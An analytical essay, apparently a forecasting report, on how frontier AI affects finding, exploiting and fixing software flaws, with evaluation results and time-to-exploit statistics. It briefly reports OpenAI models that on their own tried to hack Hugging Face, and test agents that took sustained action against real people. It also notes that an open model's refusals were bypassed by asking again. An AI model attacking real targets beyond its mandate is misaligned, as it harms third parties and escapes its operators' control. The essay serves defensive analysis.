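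Developers can also remove whole classes of flaws by rewriting programs in memory-safe languages. Many severe flaws come from memory-handling mistakes that these languages mostly prevent and languages such as C and C++ allow. For some software, developers can even prove mathematically that it is secure. Lohn notes that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly, though it could attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware is reliable.

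These methods help new software more than the software that organizations already run. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. That is now out of date, so the main obstacles are probably testing the rewritten program and getting organizations to switch to it. A factory that cannot stop production to install a patch will find replacing the whole program at least as hard.

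AI can also help organizations keep track of the systems they own, which might have prevented the Equifax breach. It can help them detect intruders from small irregularities in network traffic, and Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay to fit these tools to its own systems.

Good defenses can discourage attackers as well as stop them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a game in which the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. An exploit may not be worth developing if the defender is likely to find the flaw first or repair it soon after the break-in. The same economic reasoning worries Murphy and Stone, but here it applies to organizations that patch quickly. Some of the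 attackers these organizations discourage would presumably move on to organizations that patch slowly.

### Which lessons from floods carry over

The benefit of joining a large provider carries over best from traffic floods to software flaws. A company that runs software for its customers over the internet can protect them all by installing a fix once, much as Cloudflare's network absorbs floods for small sites. An organization that moves its email to such a provider no longer has to patch a mail server. This doesn't help with software that organizations run themselves, and, like flood protection, it makes every customer depend on one company.

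Defenders can also prepare for attacks on software flaws in advance, but they have to do so by finding the flaws early instead of by adding spare bandwidth. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found encouraging signs at large US companies that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but could not observe whether users installed the resulting patches.

Forecasters can't extrapolate the past balance between attack and defense for software flaws the way they can for traffic. Google could plan its spare capacity from a trend line because extra bandwidth has much the same effect at any scale. With software flaws, the same improvement in tools can help attackers for years and then start to help defenders, so the direction of the past trend is little help in predicting when it will turn.

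Defenders' success against floods is also less reassuring when applied to break-ins. A ten-minute failure during a flood usually causes a short outage, but an intruder with ten minutes inside a database may copy all of it. Stopping 99 percent of attacks is a good result against floods, but with break-ins the remaining 1 percent could do most of the damage.

The most relevant part of the history of flood attacks may be the attempts to repair the machines that attackers used. At x = 0.9 in the toy model, attackers could use about 15 percent of all flaws if patching went as well as the 2014 cleanup of time servers, which fixed 92 percent of the servers. They could use almost 90 percent if patching went as badly as the effort to fix open DNS servers, which barely reduced their number.

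## What has AI done so far to the discovery and exploitation of flaws?

AI has made software flaws much easier to find and exploit, but it has done far less to get them fixed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 possible flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software, and the software's maintainers had fixed 629 of them. How much attackers have gained is less clear, because the best tests use simulated networks that nobody is defending, and investigators can rarely tell after a real break-in whether the intruder used AI.

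### How long a task can AI complete?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks their progress at hacking with a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it 80 percent of the time. To estimate this, the institute gives models a set of hacking tasks and times experts on some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

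In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two models that appeared that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

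Other series roughly agree. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. These are all much shorter than the 21-month doubling time of the record DDoS attack, but the units differ. A flood twice as large takes twice the capacity to absorb, whereas a model that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily do twice the damage.

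The institute's series also has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test cannot show where its limit is. It did so within a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), which the institute keeps low so that it can compare models over time. For most tasks, the institute used experts' estimates of how long they take instead of timing anyone. The February doubling time does not depend heavily on any one model, though, because dropping any one leaves it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

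### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack by itself, planning the steps and recovering when one fails. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved more on these long attacks than on short puzzles. An early version of the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

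Both ranges were easier because their builders had planted a route for the attacker to find. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

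| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its median time was about three times as long. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its cyber ranges.

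Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the test. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they began much like an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users, so it has fewer ways in but also less to search.

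The most important limit is that no security team was watching. The result is good evidence that a model can find its own way through a reasonably well-built network once it is inside, but the tests did not measure whether it could do so unnoticed. Maschmeyer's case for the defense depends on detection, so these tests neither strengthen nor weaken it. The institute calls the result a floor for what the models can do, and it plans to test entry from outside separately in the next version.

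Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware for its FrontierCyber test, which asks models to discover zero-days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. Still, success more than doubled on two of the three levels that either model could solve. Neither model could solve the real targets at the top level.

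### Exploiting flaws and finding them

AI's ability to find flaws may improve at a different speed from its ability to exploit them. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was more worried about the exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it to everyone.

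The most careful outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It assesses discovery and exploitation separately. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

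Epoch AI found that people who had seen no difference between the two models were often looking at the early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. Newer tests did show a difference. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and scores how far the model gets toward a full exploit.

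The index shows that AI became better at attack. Only one of its benchmarks explicitly tests defense, so the index would barely show whether AI also became better at defense over the same period.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at public records. Across 21 notable organizations, newly published high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. The jump coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on searching with them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program.

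The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one low-severity flaw and reported four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that AI was already good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. That would be encouraging, because defenders gain in the long run only if they can exhaust the supply of flaws.

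Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This comparison is fairer because both searches covered nearly the same program, but Anthropic doesn't say how much effort went into each.

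Epoch AI concludes that the clearest gain in discovery is that fewer of the model's reports are wrong. This could greatly reduce the time spent checking reports. In the earlier example, each report took an hour to check and one in ten described a real flaw, so each real flaw took ten hours of checking. The security firms that Anthropic hired to check its findings confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. At that rate, each real flaw would take about 64 minutes of checking. The 94 percent includes flaws that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the actual time saved is smaller.

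### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Two programs from 2025 preceded the Mythos-class models. In August, DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 fixes. Google announced the same month that its agent Big Sleep had reported its first 20 flaws, and in October that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects.

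In the contest, the system that found a flaw also wrote the fix, and the fix rate for the planted flaws was high, at 80 percent. But the contest left out the slowest step, in which a maintainer checks the fix, considers what it might break, and releases it.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 to let selected organizations use Mythos Preview on their own software before other companies had equally capable models. Within about a month, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Anthropic has not published totals for how many of the partners' findings were confirmed or fixed.

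Its figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the count for May 22, which can be compared with the count for November 2. The last two rows are new calculations.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
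| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

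A backlog also forms before flaws are reported. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, of which Anthropic had reported just 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of earlier reports, and Anthropic says many others are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without outside review, partly because some maintainers asked for them that way. If these reports are correct about as often as the reviewed findings, false reports explain almost none of the gap between the number of flaws reported and the number fixed.

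In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been fixed: many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. The first reason was fair then, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but it no longer explains the older reports. By November, all 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, only 39 percent of the flaws would be fixed. The true share is probably lower, since some fixes must have been for later reports.

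Unannounced fixes could raise that figure, but Anthropic searches for them and counts those it finds, so overload is probably the main reason the figure is low. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that high-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average covers only the 75 of 530 such flaws that maintainers had fixed by then, and leaves out those still open, which may take much longer.

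Companies that fix their own code have fixed more flaws than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the maintainers' total by November. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the tool found, so the fix rate is unknown. The difference in totals seems to arise because employees can change their own company's program, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

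### Can outsiders check these numbers?

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the early figures suspicious because so few of the flaws had been fixed, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, searched the public catalog of known flaws early in the project and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

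Keeping unfixed flaws secret is justified, because publishing them would help attackers. To make its claims partly checkable, Anthropic keeps a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries as of November. Each entry is a hash, a short string computed from the full description of one flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text matches. This stops Anthropic from inventing a discovery later and backdating it, but it doesn't show that the entries still secret describe real flaws.

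The public record has also grown. By November, Anthropic's findings had led to 230 entries in the main catalog and 503 advisories on GitHub, though a flaw can appear in both. Schneier's complaint about verification is therefore weaker than it was in June, but he is still right that most of the flaws remain unfixed.

### What have attackers done with AI?

The two best-known intrusions, the Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about 30 targets and the theft from the Mexican government, involved ordinary commercial models that came before Mythos Preview. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude, another such model, to break into at least 17 organizations, choose which data to steal and write the ransom notes, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

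Anthropic could describe these attacks because the attackers used its service, which left it with a record of their requests. That record is strong evidence of what the attackers asked for and what the model did, but weaker evidence of how much AI mattered, since it cannot show how a team without AI would have done. Anthropic also did not name the targets of the Chinese campaign, so outsiders cannot compare its account with the victims' logs.

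Victims can see from their logs which flaw an intruder used and what he took, but they may be unable to tell whether AI or a person wrote the exploit. Nobody appears to publish a count of attacks in which AI found the flaw. The public cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample, weighted toward attackers careless enough to use a monitored service.

AI's role in an attack is easiest to establish when a company or tester loses control of its own agents. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that OpenAI models had tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face had fought them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute disclosed the following month that agents in one of its own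 cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. Neither case shows what criminals are doing, but both involved real targets, unlike the cyber ranges.

Epoch AI mentions a common skeptical argument, that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defense, because OpenAI's safeguards were on and because an intruder who steals data quietly may go unnoticed for months, as happened at Equifax.

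### Has AI changed DDoS attacks?

No measurement so far shows that AI has made floods larger or more frequent. Most claims of such an effect come from companies that sell protection against floods. Akamai, for example, gave no evidence for its claim.

The timing also gives little reason to think that AI's new skill at exploiting flaws has enlarged botnets. The record attack size jumped in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and seems not to have risen since. Attacks above 1 Tbps spiked in the second quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived, but the spike faded in the next quarter while AI models kept improving.

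AI could still have affected these figures. Epoch AI's review suggests that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, so the operators of Aisuru or Kimwolf could have used one in 2025 without anyone knowing.

The clearest effect of AI so far falls on the defenders, because the AI crawlers on Cloudflare's network make attacks harder to recognize.

### Who gains first?

Defenders got to use Mythos Preview first because Anthropic chose them. The launch partners Anthropic (2026) named were mostly very large companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with the Linux Foundation. Later in the year Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. OpenAI similarly gives only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests.

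Choosing such partners makes sense if the aim is to protect many people quickly, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux helps everyone who installs the update. But this choice does little for trailing-edge organizations, which install those updates late or run software that no partner is scanning.

The head start over rival companies was short. About three weeks after the announcement, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. The later version of Mythos Preview then widened the gap to 6 completed attempts against 3.

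A rival's model may give attackers little help if its maker can enforce safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent. A determined attacker can keep rephrasing a request, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

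Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that obstacle. Their makers cannot monitor their use, ban users or withdraw the models, and users can train them to stop refusing requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, asking again was usually enough to make it comply. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

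The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than 7 months on The Last Ones, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best even then.

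The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude may accept the weaker model, provided the attempts differ enough for one to succeed.

These lags describe models from before Mythos Preview's jump, and the institute warns that they do not predict how soon open models will repeat it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, gives an early indication of that timing. The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before its weights were public. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them.

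*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. With so few attempts, that result is hard to distinguish from the early Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. Other results show a much clearer gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models. On ExploitBench, it never built an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best US models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

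Open-weight models have therefore caught up faster on attacks against weak networks than on building difficult exploits. Small organizations with poor security lose their protection sooner than the well-defended companies that got early access to Mythos Preview.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April results between August and November 2026. By then, maintainers would not have finished fixing the flaws that Anthropic reported. More than five months after its first 1,596 reports, they had fixed at most 39 percent of those flaws, by Anthropic's count. The delay is most dangerous if attackers' models find the same flaws that Claude did. If they mostly find different ones, fixing Claude's findings faster would help less, and defenders would have to search with several models to get ahead.

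## Which indicators should forecasters track?

Forecasters should give the most weight to indicators that compare attackers with defenders, such as the share of machines still unpatched when attacks on a flaw begin. Numbers about only one side are easy to misread. Healey, for example, treated attackers' growing speed as good news for defenders in 2025 and as a danger in 2026.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

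In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) sort security statistics into three groups: threat (how attackers operate), vulnerability (how easy systems are to attack) and consequence (the harm that results). For each group, they write down what they would expect to see if defenders were gaining, then check whether data from different companies move in that direction. They study the internet as a whole, so they leave out statistics that describe only one organization's performance.

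Writing down the expectation first helps because many statistics have two plausible readings. Google saw attackers use 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50 percent more than in 2022. Attackers may have become better at finding flaws, or defenders may have closed the easier ways in. In *Is Defense Winning?*, slides on an earlier version of the framework, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) admit that many indicators are ambiguous unless read together with others.

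By 2025 the threat and vulnerability data looked mostly good for defenders, while the consequence data looked mostly bad.

| Group | Indicator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time to detect and eject an intruder | From over 400 days in 2011 to a dozen or so |
| Threat | Breaches that depend on tricking a person | Down about 25% |
| Vulnerability | Applications free of the ten most critical kinds of web flaw | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
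| Vulnerability | Share of hired testers' findings that are serious | From 20% to 11% |
| Consequence | Reported incidents per quarter | About 6.5 times the 2008 level |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident | About 15 times the 2008 level |
| Consequence | Chance that a company has an incident | Down by a third since 2008 for the largest, doubled for small ones |

The consequence figures come from Cyentia, a company that analyzes security data. Its breakdown by company size helps explain how incidents could multiply while defenses improved. Suppose 100 large companies each have a 30 percent chance of an incident in a year and 10,000 small ones each have a 1 percent chance, for a total of 130 expected incidents. If the large companies' chance falls to 20 percent and the small ones' rises to 2 percent, the expected total rises to 220. The count can also rise because companies report incidents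 they would once have kept quiet.

Some measures of the consequences of attacks improved. Ransomware gangs' revenue fell by 35 percent in 2024 because fewer victims paid, although the number of victims was close to a record. Healey and Jain warn that pressure on attackers may drive out the weakest and leave "fewer but fiercer predators".

Newer data on detection are mixed. The usual measure is dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports a median of 10 days for 2023, down from 16, in cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a rise from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. But victims detected 52 percent of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent, which counts as progress under the framework.

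Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* attributes the longer dwell time largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. The overall median can rise because Mandiant investigates more of these slow cases, even if companies detect each kind of case as quickly as before.

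### Where 63 days, five days and three hours came from

Time to exploit is the time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack. Healey and Jain report that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. They suggest that attackers had to move faster because companies were patching faster. In July 2026, Healey wrote that time to exploit had fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations took 243 days on average to patch.

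The two pairs of figures appear to come from different series. Mandiant produced the 63-day and five-day figures. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018 to 2019 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* adds 32 days for 2021 to 2022.

The figures of ten months and three hours probably come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that charts time to exploit. The site's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a mean of 304 days, or ten months, for flaws from 2021. Its mean for 2026 flaws was 2.4 days in May, and Gerlach (2026) quotes a reading of −23 hours in August. A July reading of three hours would fit between those two readings.

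| Year | Mandiant, mean | Zero Day Clock, mean | Zero Day Clock, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days (2018 to 2019) | 830 days | 771 days |
| 2021 | 32 days (2021 to 2022) | 304 days | 68 days |
| 2023 | 5 days | 127 days | 5.3 days |
| 2024 | −1 day | 53 days | 0.5 days |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | 21 days | 0 days |

The average time to exploit for 2025 is −7, 21 or 44 days, depending on who calculates it. Healey's figures of five days in 2023 and three hours in 2026 come from different series, so they don't form a single trend. In the Zero Day Clock's own series, the fall started from 127 days, not five. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports another series, from the security company Flashpoint, which fell from 745 days in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

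### Did attackers really get faster?

Mandiant's average can be negative because it is measured from when the maker releases a patch, and attackers use zero-days before that. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 figure were zero-days. The share of zero-days therefore affects the average as much as attackers' speed does.

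Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and other flaws 100 days after it. If 58 percent of the flaws are zero-days, the average time from patch to exploitation is about 25 days. If 70 percent are zero-days, the average falls to 9 days, although no attacker has become faster.

Those percentages are the actual figures for 2018 to 2019 and for 2023. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 exploited flaws for Mandiant and found that attackers had first exploited only 42 percent of them after the patch. The average time to exploit was then 63 days, but the median was already negative because more than half of the flaws were zero-days.

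Mandiant's data also allow a comparison that excludes zero-days. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first used 12 percent of all the flaws within a week of the patch and another 15 percent within a month. Dividing by the 42 percent of flaws that were not zero-days gives the shares below. The 2023 shares come from CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

| Flaws first exploited after the patch | 2018 to 2019 | 2023 |
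|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | About 25 | 41 |
| Exploited within a week | 29% | 29% |
| Exploited within a month | 64% | 56% |

By this calculation, attackers in 2023 were no faster in the first month than they had been five years earlier. The samples are small, but they don't support the idea that faster patching had forced attackers to hurry. The proportion of zero-days and the number of very late cases did change. The earlier study included flaws first exploited many years after their patches, and a single delay of nine years adds about 55 days to an average across 60 flaws. The study does not give the 63-day average or explain how Mandiant treated such cases when calculating it.

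Jericho, who works on Flashpoint's competing database, found that the Zero Day Clock's site defines the interval it measures in two ways (*Zero Day Clock*, 2026). One definition ends the interval at confirmed exploitation, and the other ends it at the release of an exploit, which attackers may never use.

The starting date is also unreliable. The site starts counting when a flaw enters the US National Vulnerability Database, and Tenable's *Cyber Risk Lurks in the Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* found that this happens 15 days after disclosure on average. If a researcher discloses a flaw on March 1, attackers use it on March 5 and the database lists it on March 16, the site records −11 days instead of 4 and wrongly counts the flaw as a zero-day.

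This may explain why the site's count of zero-days is so high. Jericho found 320 for 2024 on the site and 89 in Flashpoint's database. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, which is within the range of the previous four years.

Two further errors exaggerate the decline:

- Exploitation dates for the early years are often too late. CISA started its catalog of exploited flaws only in November 2021, and the site uses the date on which a flaw entered the catalog as the date of the attack. A flaw that attackers used in 2018 could therefore appear to have gone unused for three years. The site takes earlier dates from another database where it can.
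- Recent years contain only the fast cases. Suppose attackers use equal numbers of flaws 0, 30, 300 and 900 days after disclosure, every year. The true mean is about 308 days. Someone who checks after 100 days has seen only the flaws used after 0 and 30 days, and calculates a mean of 15.

Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI on software* reports that all of the 2026 flaws were exploited within six weeks, while about 24 percent of the 2025 flaws took longer. A gap like this would appear even if attackers had not sped up, because Zero Day Clock leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The May 2026 figure is also based on only 44 flaws, compared with 483 for 2025.

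These errors also affect the site's forecasts. Zero Day Clock fits an exponential curve to the yearly figures and predicts a one-minute average in 2028, which Jericho doubts. An exponential curve of this kind can never fall below zero, but the average had already fallen below zero by August 2026.

Attackers probably got somewhat faster, since all three series fell, but nobody knows by how much. AI cannot explain most of the decline, because the Zero Day Clock's median had already dropped from 771 days to about five for flaws from 2023, long before models could attack a simulated network on their own. AI Era's *Zero Day Clock* links a sharp drop between 2023 and 2024 to AI, but the milestones it lists all date from 2025 and 2026.

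Healey argues that the direction of a trend is enough, a point he repeated in an email quoted in Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025). This holds only if the errors in the data stay about the same from year to year. If a series overstates the early years and understates the recent ones, the errors add a false downward trend.

### How long does patching take?

Healey doesn't explain what the 243 days cover. The nearest published figure is the software-testing company Veracode's average of eight and a half months, or about 259 days, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Software Vulnerabilities Take Almost Nine Months to Patch*. If Healey's figure is of this kind, it measures how long organizations take to fix application flaws, most of which attackers never exploit, rather than how long they take to install a patch after its maker releases it.

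Other estimates are much shorter.

| Estimate | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 259 days, mean | Fixing flaws in software (Veracode) | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 48 to 76 days, with little trend | Fixing flaws found in scans (Edgescan) | xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry* |
| 43 days, median, up from 32 | Patching flaws (Verizon and CrowdStrike data) | Millares (2026), in *Dataminr* |
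| 37 days, median, down from 112 in 2017 | Resolving serious flaws found by hired testers (Cobalt) | Healey and Jain |
| 1 to 7 days for 74% of organizations | Fixing serious flaws, by their own account | Sutherland (2026), in *74% of Organizations Remediate Vulnerabilities Within a Week* |

The choice of average matters too. Cyentia calculated a mean of about 70 days and a median of 20 for the same set of fixes. A few very slow fixes raised the mean. Both numbers leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, as does Anthropic's two-week average for open-source fixes.

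Trends in patching speed also conflict. Cobalt's median time to fix flaws fell by two-thirds, while Veracode's average rose by 47 percent in five years. Healey and Jain cite both companies as evidence that software is improving, but they use Veracode's data on the number of flaws and leave out its data on how long flaws take to fix.

### The gap between the two times

For a patched flaw, the danger depends on how long machines stay exposed after attacks begin:

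exposure = time to patch − time to exploit

The exposure can grow even when defenders speed up, if attackers speed up more, and the reverse is also true. Whether it grew or shrank depends on which of the two patching trends is combined with the fall in Mandiant's figure from 63 days to five. Veracode's earlier average was about 176 days, calculated back from the 47 percent rise.

| Patching data | Earlier exposure | Later exposure | Who gained? |
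|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 112 − 63 = 49 days | 37 − 5 = 32 days | Defense |
| Veracode | 176 − 63 = 113 days | 259 − 5 = 254 days | Offense |

These illustrations are rough because the patching data cover different flaws from Mandiant's. But they show why the same fall in time to exploit can occur whether defense is improving or getting worse. Healey's optimism in 2025 and alarm in 2026 could both be right if exposure shrank and then grew, though none of the figures he cites establishes that it did.

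A better measurement would compare how quickly attackers exploit and defenders fix the same flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* comes closest, using more than a billion records of fixes from 10,000 organizations. Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, traced 52 prominent flaws and found that organizations fixed 88 percent of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had an exploit for half of the 52 before public disclosure, so organizations could not have fixed those first. Among the other 26, attackers were faster for about 20, or 77 percent.

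Qualys chose high-profile flaws that attackers had used, so those 52 are not a fair sample. Forecasters would learn more by tracking, for every known exploited flaw, the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched on the day of the first confirmed attack and again 30 days later. For a zero-day, the first share is 100 percent, so the second shows how quickly defenders patch. Neither share depends on an average, which one nine-year delay can distort.

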